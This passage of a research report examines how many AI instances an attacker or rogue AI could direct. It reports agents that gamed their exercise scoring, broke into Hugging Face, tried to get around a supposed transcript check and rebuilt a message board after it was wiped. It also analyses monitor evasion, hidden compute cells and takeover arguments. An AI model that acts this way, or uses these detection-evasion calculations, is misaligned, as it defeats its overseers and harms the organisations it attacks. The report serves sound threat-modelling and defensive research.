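In the report's terms, the directed workforce was about 700, drawn from an available workforce of tens of thousands. Roughly 95% of the participants were instances of an internal model that METR describes as highly persistent, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the internal model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

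The agents were trying to cheat on their exercises, many of which were impossible to solve as set. They were trying to find out from Hugging Face's files how the automated scoring worked. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was somewhat cautiously exploring what it could do.

### How the 700 divided their work

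The agents formed a hierarchy that no one had designed. One agent with a large remaining budget inherited the notes of the agent that had founded the board, then began handing out assignments. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents that received work from it often passed parts on to others, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received a task that originated with it. During the attack, different agents took over as coordinators and assigned the rest to separate lines of work.

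The agents also invented rules for sharing resources. An agent could claim ownership of a file, ask others to hold off, or announce a plan and invite a veto. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown before replacing it. The owner later thanked the teammate. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, which was too short for anyone to reply. Agents also overwrote each other's work and occasionally posted under the wrong name. After one such mix-up, they began signing important messages cryptographically, though at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

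METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own exercise so that the others could learn from the result. For example, an agent could set up a script that reported on the scoring process after its own run ended, which would not have helped a lone agent. METR cautions that much of the coordination may have distracted the agents rather than helped them.

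Within hours of founding the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the answer to any exercise. They did not submit these answers directly, because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject anyone who had cheated. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check. Having hundreds of agents on the problem did not correct this mistake. They spent days trying to get around the supposed check, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to do so.

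The team also depended on a few members. The eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early on 12 July, and activity fell sharply. The decline may partly reflect that so many ordinary participants also stopped, and that the search had produced little of use.

OpenAI's researchers told METR that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. METR also notes, citing an AISI report, that other companies' agents have done the same.

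### What the cases leave out

None of the software teams had a comparison group. Nobody ran the Bun translation with 16 instances instead of 64, or built Cursor's browser with a single agent given the same number of tokens. METR judged that the Hugging Face attackers achieved more together than they could have alone, but this is expert opinion, since METR did not rerun the episode with isolated agents. The cases establish that teams of this size can finish certain jobs, but not how much the last hundred agents added.

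The published cases are also a selected group. Developers have little reason to write about an expensive agent team that produced nothing, so the average project looks better than it is. For attacks, the bias could go either way. Anthropic can detect misuse of Claude but not of an open model run on private hardware, and the attackers it catches may be less careful than those it misses. But a campaign run by AI is also more newsworthy than the many ordinary ones.

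Companies control much of what outsiders learn. OpenAI chose the dates METR could investigate, which excluded both the earlier message boards in training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges considering the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Anthropic has promised METR wider access to Anthropic's own incidents, including transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred.

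The amount of material also made the attack hard to investigate. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, mostly by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Its agents wrote well over a thousand pages, but they missed data and sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view. METR could not have done the work in that time without them, but its staff could check only part of what they produced.

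Surveys avoid some of these biases because they don't depend on companies disclosing incidents. In an October 2026 poll of US adults, Epoch AI found no detectable rise in cyber incidents. This is evidence against a large increase in attacks that people notice, such as account theft, but a sample of the public would almost certainly miss espionage against thirty organisations.

A poll can also miss a moderate increase. If 10% of people report an incident one year and each year's poll has 2,000 respondents, the figure would have to rise by nearly two percentage points, or about a fifth, before the change could be distinguished from chance variation.

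## Which attack plans a large AI workforce makes feasible

Analysts use a threat model partly to decide which plans they can ignore. They break a plan into steps, estimate the work in each, and compare the total with the labour an attacker has. Suppose a plan needs 200,000 hours of skilled work. The crime syndicate RAND describes has ten people for six months, or about 10,000 hours, so analysts would rule the plan out for it. They would still consider the plan for a top state agency, whose 1,000 people could do the work in five weeks.

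At Epoch AI's prices for GPT-5, 200,000 hours of software work within the model's abilities would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. The syndicate's $1 million might cover that, in which case lack of labour no longer rules the plan out, though lack of something else still might. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that useful work may also depend on local information, specialised tools and permissions, and concludes that the number of copies doesn't adequately measure what they can do. An analyst therefore has to judge the effect of extra copies on each step of a plan.

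### Four kinds of step

| Kind of step | Example | Effect of more copies | Effect of faster copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible labour | Reading a million stolen documents | Finishes sooner, almost in proportion | The same |
| Dependent reasoning | Working out how one unfamiliar network fits together | Small after the first few | Finishes sooner, almost in proportion |
| Waiting on the outside world | A reply, a delivery, a bank transfer | None for one case, but many cases can wait at once | None |
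| Actions that risk discovery | Trying to enter a guarded system | More attempts and more alarms | More attempts before defenders respond |

Reading is the clearest example of work that can be divided among many instances. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had language models search about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The cheapest models of the time could process them all for $60 to $100. A person who spent ten seconds on each email would need about 1,400 hours, which would cost $70,000 at $50 an hour. Older scanning software cost $1.50, but it found about half as many passwords and raised more false alarms.

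Writing a tailored message to each of 100,000 people is just as easy to divide among copies. Copies that work around the clock can also answer people whenever they reply.

Extra copies help much less when each reasoning step depends on the last, because of Amdahl's law. In early 2026, such reasoning was the main obstacle to attacks without human help. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes an international review as saying that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". A thousand more copies would not have fixed that, but better models have partly fixed it. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed later that year, single instances worked for 10 to 34 hours and got into real systems.

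Waiting matters most to an attacker with one target. If a fraudster has 10,000 conversations open, a week's wait for each victim's reply makes little difference.

The last kind of step is the least intuitive. Suppose each attempt to enter a system has a 1% chance of success and a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the operation at once. The attacker then has an even chance of getting in before the alarm. In general:

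**chance of success before discovery ≈ p ÷ (p + q)**

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and q is the chance that it triggers the alarm. The number of copies doesn't appear in the formula, so ten thousand copies do no better than one, though they reach the outcome sooner.

Copies start to matter when defenders respond slowly. If defenders take ten hours to respond after the first alarm and each copy makes one attempt an hour, a single copy gets ten more attempts, which raises its overall chance of success from 50% to about 55%. A hundred copies get 1,000 more attempts, which makes success almost certain if the attempts are independent. Real responses can take longer than ten hours. Hugging Face took about two days to shut out the agents that had broken in.

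An attacker who spreads attempts over thousands of unconnected targets can also continue after many attempts are detected, since one victim's discovery needn't warn the others. A secret plan against a single well-defended target would not survive repeated detection.

Agents that already work inside an organisation trigger fewer alarms. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), they combine an insider's broad access with an outsider's ability to act at scale. If an agent's job includes reading the company's files, nobody is likely to notice if it reads them for another purpose. A step that would expose an outsider is ordinary work for that agent, and it can be divided among many instances.

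### Plans with a low return per target

An hour-long software task costs $50 to $100 from a person and $1 to $10 from GPT-5. Some plans are worth attempting only at the lower cost. For example, a hypothetical fraud might need one hour of work per target and have a 2% chance of earning $500, or $10 per target on average. At these rates, it would lose money with human labor but break even or profit with GPT-5.

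| Who does the work | Cost per target | Average result per target | Result for 100,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at $100 an hour | $100 | −$90 | −$9 million |
| Person at $50 an hour | $50 | −$40 | −$4 million |
| Model at $10 an hour | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Model at $1 an hour | $1 | +$9 | +$900,000 |

Carlini and colleagues use a simple formula for the same reasoning:

**value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a weakness and building the attack**

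An attacker who relies on human labor has to choose between spending months on one rich target, such as a bank, and running one generic attack on millions of people, which earns much less per person than tailored attacks would. Most people are safe from tailored attacks because they aren't worth a skilled criminal's time.

Cheap labour removes some of that protection and also makes obscure software worth attacking. Suppose a product has 2,000 users, each worth $10 to an attacker. An attacker who needs a $50,000 human team to find a flaw in it loses $30,000, but one who uses a model to find the flaw for $5,000 makes $15,000. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) also predicts that agents will lower the cost of customising each additional attack.

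Unreliable models are good enough for much of this work. Carlini and colleagues argue that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. This holds when a failed attempt wastes only labour, but not when it alerts the defender.

Comparing the model's cost with an engineer's pay overstates the saving, though, because most of Conti's staff earned only about $6 to $12 an hour. At those wages, the fraud in the table would nearly break even if done by hand, and the Bun project's cost of $27 for each hour of human work would be more than paying staff. The saving is largest on skilled work, which a gang can't hire people to do for $12 an hour. Instances could also finish sooner, before warnings had spread very far. Conti's 87 staff would need about seven months for 100,000 hours of work, while 1,000 instances at GPT-5's rate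 could do it in 3 to 32 days.

Somebody also has to collect and launder the money. Those steps have to wait for banks and could expose the fraud, so they may become the new limit on its size.

Carlini and colleagues thought the models of early 2025 would give state agencies little extra help, because the agencies already had the staff they needed. The state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed six months later is evidence against this, since the group behind it chose to have AI do most of the hands-on work.

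### From numbers to a threat to civilisation

Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes takes the argument from labour much further. It aims to show that AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people:

1. Someone builds an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do.
2. The computing power used to train it can run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.
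3. The copies earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, so their number grows into the billions.
4. They coordinate against people.
5. They secure places where nobody can switch them off, then develop or take over enough military equipment to win.

The first premise was partly true by late 2026. In AISI's hacking exercises, the best models completed tasks that take a skilled person about 14 hours. But a remote employee also decides what to work on, deals with colleagues and keeps projects going for years, and no published test covers a job of that length.

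Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million is well above most of the others, which go as low as Greenblatt's 20,000. The argument can still hold with a smaller number, since a plan needs only enough workers to carry out its steps. Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few AI systems, which he describes with Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system in that world could break into some servers, make a few copies of itself, recruit human helpers and rent more computing power with its earnings.

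That version replaces the premise about numbers with one about growth, which requires money. Karnofsky suggests earning it through research and financial trading. A few thousand excellent traders might do well, but a hundred million would mostly compete with each other for the same profits.

The coordination in the fourth step is an assumption. The Hugging Face attack shows that hundreds of agents can organise themselves for a few days, but this falls far short of millions of copies keeping a shared plan secret for months or years.

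Even if all those premises hold, the size of the AI workforce doesn't by itself determine who wins. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most governments would rightly be alarmed. But if the plan ends in new weapons or factories, the last steps are building, testing and waiting for deliveries. Extra copies speed up the design but don't shorten construction much, and a weapons factory is hard to hide.

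The argument is much stronger if people have put AI systems in charge of vehicles, robots and weapons, because those people would already have done the slow steps.

### Amodei's version

Amodei relies less on headcount. The instances in his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" are much faster and more capable than people, so the country gains on reasoning where each step depends on the last, as well as on work that can be split among many instances. He thinks it would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to, though waiting for the physical world to respond may slow it down. He thinks the danger is that training is unpredictable, and that some of the strange behaviour it produces could be both persistent and destructive. He rejects the view that AI systems will inevitably seek power.

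Amodei also describes a government or company that owns such a workforce and uses it to seize power. This plan doesn't depend on the weakest premise in Karnofsky's argument, because the instances only have to follow orders. Repressive governments today depend on people to carry out their orders, and some of them refuse. A government that needed very few people would not face that restraint.

One of his examples is an AI that reads billions of conversations to find pockets of disloyalty. At the Enron test's rate of $60 to $100 for half a million emails, a billion messages of similar length would cost $120,000 to $200,000. A person spending ten seconds on each message would need about 1,400 years of full-time work. Hints of dissent are harder to recognise than passwords, but even a hundred times the price would be $12 million to $20 million, which many states could pay. A government would still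 need access to the conversations.

### Bodies, servers, rival AIs and defenders

An AI without a body could still recruit people and operate machines remotely, as Karnofsky points out in reply to a common objection. Amodei notes that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. But human helpers would work at human speed, and some might report the plan. If each of 100 helpers independently had a 2% chance of going to the police, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. Helpers who didn't know what they were part of would be less likely to report it, but they would also be harder to use for anything openly criminal.

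A second objection is that people can switch off the servers. Karnofsky answered that a large AI population could rent other servers through human allies or hide on a company's own servers. Parts of this have become more realistic since 2022. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports experiments in which publicly available models broke into computers and copied themselves, but notes that a rogue frontier system would also have to steal or recreate its own weights and might need far more hardware. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs.

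The objection is stronger for larger workforces. At the earlier rate of 5 to 50 workers per H100-equivalent, about one rack is enough for a thousand workers, and a criminal could keep it in an ordinary building. A million workers would need roughly 110 to 1,100 racks, which draw 17 to 170 megawatts. Few places have that much spare electricity, and buying that many chips would attract attention. A workforce of millions could probably stay hidden only among the legitimate work in someone else's data centre.

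Karnofsky argues that other AI systems won't keep a hostile one in check if they side with each other against people. Amodei makes a weaker assumption, that models may go wrong in similar ways because developers train them in similar ways and many may derive from a few base models. He adds that a few hostile instances could still do great damage with technologies that favour the attacker. In the Hugging Face attack, instances of two different OpenAI models joined the same effort, which offers some support for the worry about shared failures but is weaker evidence about models from rival companies.

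Defenders can run copies as well. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues for using hacking agents in defence. The search for software flaws can be divided among copies, and a company can give its agents the source code and let them try thousands of attacks without having to avoid detection. Amodei has some hope that defence can keep up in cybersecurity if people invest in it.

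Fixing a software flaw takes longer than finding one. Someone has to write the fix, check that it breaks nothing and persuade every user to install it, and much of that time is spent waiting. Large firms can manage this, but the maker of a product with 2,000 users may have no security staff, and cheap labour makes such targets profitable to attack. Amodei is more pessimistic about biology, where a pathogen spreads by itself while defenders have to organise tests, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people.

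Karnofsky expects warning signs before any takeover, but he doubts they would be enough. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people go quickly from isolated trouble to open fighting once they see a chance of winning. The analogy is reasonable for AI systems hiding a shared aim, but it fits the incidents of 2026 less well because those agents hardly tried to wait for a better moment.

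### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a more basic criticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a very capable system can still have little power to change the world, because people and institutions decide what it may control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those decisions to take decades, since organisations have to rearrange their work around any new technology and need evidence before they trust it with something important. An AI system would have to prove itself in minor jobs first, and dangerous faults would tend to show up there.

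They also want defences placed where the harm would occur. A model can't always detect that the email it is writing is part of a fraud, but an email filter or a bank can check for fraud whoever wrote the message. Defenders can use AI to strengthen those checks.

This argument is strong when applied to a large AI workforce, and it holds even if AI becomes very capable. A hundred million copies without money, accounts or authority have very little power, and adding another hundred million doesn't change that. Their power depends on how much access people grant, and people can grant it slowly, limit it and take it back.

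The events of 2026 give this argument mixed support. Hugging Face removed hundreds of capable agents within days, and the damage was limited. But institutions control permissions less well than the argument requires. No one had decided to give those agents access to the company, or to connect the models in Anthropic's tests to the internet.

Proving a system in minor jobs first is also an imperfect safeguard, because it assumes that the model will behave the same way when the stakes rise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that did so could pass every minor trial and still misbehave later.

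Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore most convincing when applied to plans that need armies, factories or political authority, and less convincing for mass fraud, which requires little more than email accounts and a way to get paid.

### Instance counts in official frameworks

Governments now treat loss of control as a risk to manage. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) lists the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 as policies that cover it explicitly. Guidance on assessing the risk is detailed in places, but little of it covers how many instances an analyst should assume.

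The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for the most advanced models, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists "scalability" as a source of risk and gives running in parallel as an example. It also lists access to computing power and a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems or fail to coordinate with them. It gives no numbers for any of these.

The same chapter defines a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, which is almost identical to RAND's definition of a crime syndicate. If such a group spent half its budget on instances at about $1,100 a month each, it could run around 150 of them for three months. Those instances would add the labour of 60 to 600 people on the software tasks that GPT-5 could do. The group would still fit the definition's headcount and budget, but a developer that had prepared for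 ten people's work would be badly underprepared.

The Code also requires developers to get as much capability out of a model in testing as the relevant attackers could, and to give testers enough computing power for long and parallel runs. To meet that standard, developers have to estimate how many instances those attackers would use, though the Code doesn't give a number.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risk of loss of control into three factors: what AI systems can do, whether they tend to use those abilities harmfully, and where people deploy them. The relevant abilities include a model's ability to copy itself. Deployment covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach (including cloud computing), and what it has permission to do. A figure for how many instances are running would fit naturally under what the AI can reach, but the report's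 discussion gives none. The report names the lack of detailed threat modelling as a key gap in the evidence.

Other reviews take a similar approach. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats self-copying as a property that a model has or lacks. The Singapore Consensus recognises that a loss of control could involve one AI system or many, and it calls for safeguards against increasingly "numerous" agents, but it also gives no figure for their number.

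Developers also focus on abilities. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and most leading developers test new models for abilities relevant to loss of control. These tests show what a model can do in the set-up the testers chose, which may be very different from what 100,000 instances could do together. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) assumes that every instance of an untrusted model has the same hostile goal, and describes this as conservative because Google DeepMind doesn't expect such complete coordination. The assumption in effect sets the directed share of those instances at 100%, but it doesn't specify how many instances there are.

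Explicit numbers of AI copies appear mainly in scenarios, such as the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in AI 2027 or the 2,500 in Steinhardt's story. Officials have good reason to be cautious about giving a number, because capacity is growing so fast that any fixed figure would soon be out of date. They could still publish a dated range or tie the number to a stock of chips. RAND's headcounts for human attackers are also rough, but they are useful because defenders find it easier to plan against ten people than against "a group".

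### What a threat model should record

Five quantities describe an AI workforce well enough to compare it with what an attack plan requires. The example is a criminal group that runs an open model on one rack of 72 chips for three weeks.

| Quantity | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Instances at once | 290 | Divisible labour, and the number of cases that can wait at the same time |
| Serial speed | 35 tokens per second | Time needed for dependent reasoning |
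| Context length | 128,000 tokens | How much each instance can keep in view, and how many fit on the chips |
| Duration | 21 days | Total work, time for outside events, and exposure to discovery |
| Share directed at the plan | 100% | How much of the available workforce counts |

Leaving out one of these figures can change the result greatly. With short contexts, the same rack could run about 11,000 instances, so an analyst who recorded only the headcount could be wrong by a factor of nearly 40. The directed share is 100% here because the group owns the rack, but it could be well under 1% for disobedient instances inside a company.

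The record should also name the model, because readers can't tell from the other figures what it can do or how many tokens it needs for a task. If this model needs 0.8 million to 8 million tokens for a day of human work, as GPT-5 did, the group gets 2,300 to 23,000 person-days of work in its three weeks. Ten people working for six months would supply about 1,250 person-days.

The analyst can then compare these figures with the steps of a particular plan. Suppose the plan needs 1,900 person-days of divisible labour, 60 days of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, and 40 days of waiting for other people to act. The rack supplies enough labour in total. But one instance does between 0.4 and 4 days of human work in a day, so the reasoning alone takes 15 to 150 days. If the waiting can't overlap with the reasoning, the group would need at least 55 days, and renting a second rack would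 not shorten that.

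## How much of the workforce an AI could use for its own ends

The criminals in that example owned the rack, so they could direct every instance on it. An AI system pursuing its own aim inside a company is in a much weaker position, because nearly all copies of its model are busy with users' tasks on servers that belong to the developer or a cloud provider, and each copy lasts only as long as its session. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers at OpenAI is therefore an upper limit on the workforce such a system could direct. The actual number depends on whether every copy shares the aim, whether the AI has diverted only a small part of the developer's computing, or whether it runs on hardware from elsewhere.

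### When every copy has the same aim

If training has given a model a hostile aim, every copy has it, and two copies in the same situation will probably respond the same way. But copies are rarely in the same situation. A copy translating a lease, for example, may have no tools, and it has no direct way to learn whether any other copy has started to act on the aim.

Such a copy also has very little effort to spare. If every copy secretly devoted a thousandth of its output to the shared aim, the total would equal the output of 7,000 workers. But at Epoch AI's assumed 4,000 tokens per message, each message would contribute four tokens, or about three words. A coding agent that writes a million tokens a day could divert about 750 words a day, enough for a note but not for much work. A few thousand instances that did nothing else could accomplish far more with the same total output.

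A copy can also serve the AI's aim without writing anything extra, by doing its user's task slightly differently. For example, a model with a hidden preference for one supplier could recommend that supplier in a million conversations. A token count would miss this kind of influence, which only helps with aims that many small changes in behavior can advance.

Even agents that can communicate don't all join in. METR counted about 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, at most 7% of those OpenAI had launched.

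### Whether copies can coordinate without communicating

A shared aim would be more useful if copies could act on it together without exchanging messages. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can often do this by choosing the option that stands out. Two strangers who have to meet in a town might both go to the main station at noon. Game theorists call such an option a focal point or Schelling point.

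Copies of one model are much better than people at choosing the same answer. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming a city. When matching earned a reward, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When giving different answers earned the reward, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its written reasoning but had little effect on the results, so the similarity seems to come mostly from the models themselves rather than from knowing who the partner is.

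More reasoning doesn't seem to help either. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on two sets of questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer depended more on culture. One model, gpt-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on a shuffled list.

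To carry out an attack, copies of a model have to make some of the same choices, such as where to meet, and some different ones, such as which job each will do. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested both abilities in one-round games, telling each copy only that the other players ran the same model. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always beat the standard benchmark for players who choose independently. Several small open models did well when they had to match but scored close to the worst possible when they had to choose different actions, because both copies reasoned to the same one.

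Most of the small models also fell below the benchmark in games with four to six agents, especially when each agent had three actions instead of two. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of these larger games because of the cost, so the results provide little evidence of how a large group of leading models would do.

### Larger groups and a forbidden wiki

Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, tested conditions closer to those of a real incident. They gave up to 128 copies of a model the same four-question quiz. The answers were random numbers, and each copy's private notes contained only two of them. The copies could all write on a shared wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so one copy could read another's page only by guessing its exact title. The instructions prohibited sharing answers and did not mention that the other players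 were copies.

Tan and colleagues measured how often a copy that lacked an answer got it right after reading it on another copy's page. Across five open models, the average success rate rose from 17% with two copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. Larger groups do better because a copy needs to find only one useful page. For example, if each copy that has the answer has a 5% chance of posting it under the title another copy tries, eight such copies give a 34% chance of success and 64 give 96%. The measured rates rise more slowly, partly because a copy that tries an unusual title may find nothing however many other copies there are.

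This calculation, based on how pairs of copies behaved, predicted the results for groups of up to 16 to within about two percentage points. In the largest groups, most models shared more than the calculation predicted. For example, copies of Gemma 3 27B posted their own answers more often after seeing a page full of other copies' notes. Being in a large group can therefore lead copies to break the rule when they would have followed it in a small one.

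The sharing rate varied widely between models. With 128 copies, it was 13% for Qwen3-32B and 93% for Gemma 3 27B. In a comparison of 14 models, more capable ones did not share more. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never shared answers while the rule was in force but did so in 55% of cases when the researchers removed it, so they were able to coordinate and had obeyed the instruction not to. An analyst can't infer from identical weights alone that copies will work together against their instructions.

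The game covers only the first step, in which copies find a place to exchange information. Once they have one, they can assign different jobs by message, as the Hugging Face attackers did, so their difficulty in acting differently without communicating matters much less. In groups larger than 16, Tan and colleagues also tested only open models of up to 32 billion weights.

Groups that mixed two models shared less than the average of the two models on their own, because each model favoured different page titles. This makes a silent alliance between rival companies' models less likely, but other experiments have produced conflicting results on how well unfamiliar agents cooperate. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that leading models struggled to coordinate with independently developed partners even in very simple settings, largely because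 they reasoned poorly about what the partner believed. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that coding agents worked well with partners they had never met, including agents built on other model families. The difference may come from the set-ups, since Hayler and colleagues deliberately gave their agents only simple, general-purpose software.

### Diverting a small share of a developer's computing

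If an AI diverted one thousandth of 7 million workers, it would have 7,000, or seven times the headcount of the top state operation in RAND's classification. It could match RAND's 1,000 people with one part in 7,000. OpenAI used about 480,000 H100-equivalents to run its models at the time of Epoch AI's estimate, so one thousandth would be 480, or fewer than three racks. Ordinary changes in customer demand are much larger than that.

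Even this small share would not be easy to take, because large data centres schedule their work and a job normally has an owner, a budget and a log. A group of instances working for itself would have to pass as a requested job for as long as its plan took.

A rogue deployment is a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that these agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined shutdown effort, though METR expected this to change as models improved.

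### How exposure grows with the number of instances

Each extra instance adds labor but also raises the risk of discovery. If each of n instances independently has a chance q of being noticed, the chance that someone notices at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^n, the same formula used earlier for repeated attempts.

If q is 1 in 10,000, an invented figure, there is about a 10% chance that someone notices at least one of 1,000 instances, and about a 63% chance with 10,000 instances. For the 7,000 diverted instances (counting one instance per worker), the chance is 50%. The risk grows with time in the same way. If 1 in 10,000 is each instance's risk per day, running 1,000 instances for 30 days carries a 95% chance of at least one discovery.

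But copies of one model behave alike, so a monitor that misses one will tend to miss the others. The table compares independent instances with two kinds of correlation, keeping each instance's average risk of detection at 1 in 10,000. In the middle case, there is a 90% chance that the monitor can't recognise the model's behaviour at all and a 10% chance that it can, in which case it detects each instance with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

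| Instances | Independent | Partly correlated | All noticed or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 7,000 | 50% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 70,000 | 99.9% | 10% | 0.01% |

Correlation between instances makes a large workforce less likely to be discovered, but it makes each discovery much worse for the AI. With 10,000 independent instances, the monitor flags one on average, and investigators may learn little from it about the rest. In the partly correlated case, if the monitor recognises the behaviour at all, it flags about ten instances, and investigators can search every other log for the same pattern. Defenders who rely on the formula for independent instances will overestimate the chance that scale alone exposes a rogue deployment, so they should also test whether their monitors could miss the same behaviour in every copy.

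Odd behavior can continue after a developer notices it. A few days before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wiped a message board its agents had improvised, and agents soon started another.

### The smallest useful site outside a developer

An AI could avoid the developer's monitors by running instances on hardware elsewhere. It would first need either a copy of its own weights or an open model, which might not share its aim.

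Each separate site then needs enough fast memory for a full set of weights. A trillion 4-bit weights take up about 500 gigabytes, which fills more than six H100s or nearly three of the newer Blackwell chips. A common server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which leaves 140 gigabytes for the instances' KV caches.

If the model compresses its cache to 60 kilobytes per token, an instance with 128,000 tokens of context needs about 7.7 gigabytes. One server can then hold 18 instances. At the earlier rate of 0.4 to 4 workers per instance, they would do the work of 7 to 70 people on software tasks within the model's abilities. Renting the server would cost nearly $12,000 a month at $2 an hour for each chip.

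Spreading the same chips over many places makes them harder to find but wastes memory, because every site needs its own set of weights:

| Arrangement of ten servers | Memory used for weights | Memory left for caches | Instances with long contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 500 gigabytes | 5,900 gigabytes | 770 |
| Ten separate sites | 5,000 gigabytes | 1,400 gigabytes | 180 |

Hiding in ten places thus reduces the AI's workforce by about three quarters. The loss is greater for a larger model. The 10-trillion-weight model in Dean's calculation for AI 2027 would need about 5,000 gigabytes of memory, or eight of these servers, to run even one copy. An ordinary data-centre network could connect the servers. Dean's model is 50,000 numbers wide, so at one byte per number, each token requires sending about 50 kilobytes from one server to the next. An ordinary connection that carries 1 gigabyte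 per second could handle 20,000 tokens per second, enough for about 570 instances at 35 tokens per second.

### Could an AI buy or rent enough computing power?

AI safety researchers disagree about how well controls on chips and payments would work against a rogue AI. Those who expect them to work argue that the more labour the AI uses, the more chips, electricity and money it needs, which makes its operation easier to find and shut down. They concede that it may be hard to stop an AI from earning money through crime, but they think governments and cloud companies could fairly easily stop it from buying computing power with that money.

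The other side points out that nobody tracks most gaming cards or many of the data-centre chips already in circulation, and that some providers rent out eight-chip servers with little or no check on the customer's identity. An AI could recruit people to buy hardware or set up a start-up to buy it. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, other countries might keep looser ones to attract business. A few servers would fit in an ordinary office building. An operation split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells could survive the loss of several, as hacker networks and insurgent groups often have.

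Even researchers who think a rogue AI would be hard to eliminate expect the world to limit it to a small share of all chips, and they doubt that it could compete with companies that own far more. They also doubt that human-level ability would be enough for it to take over.

A small share could still matter. A hundred hidden servers would contain 800 H100s, or 0.005% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide. They could run about 1,800 instances, equivalent to 700 to 7,000 workers, for roughly $1.2 million a month in rent. If controls kept a rogue AI to that level, it could not carry out plans that need millions of workers, but it could still commit mass fraud or search for software flaws, provided the work earned enough to cover the rent.

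The argument for separate cells also depends on the cells being different. If each of the hundred sites independently has a 2% chance of discovery in a month, the AI loses only two sites a month on average. If every site pays through the same channel or rents from the same kind of provider, the first discovery may expose them all. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies that can't communicate often make the same choice even when they are trying to differ, which makes it harder for the AI to keep isolated cells different. Cells that stay in contact could agree on different methods, but their messages would connect them.

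### A workforce that someone can halt at once

Instances on a developer's chips all depend on the same servers for every token they write, so shutting down those servers would stop them all at once. To stop a large human team, police have to find and arrest its members one by one, and anyone they miss keeps their skills and can join another group.

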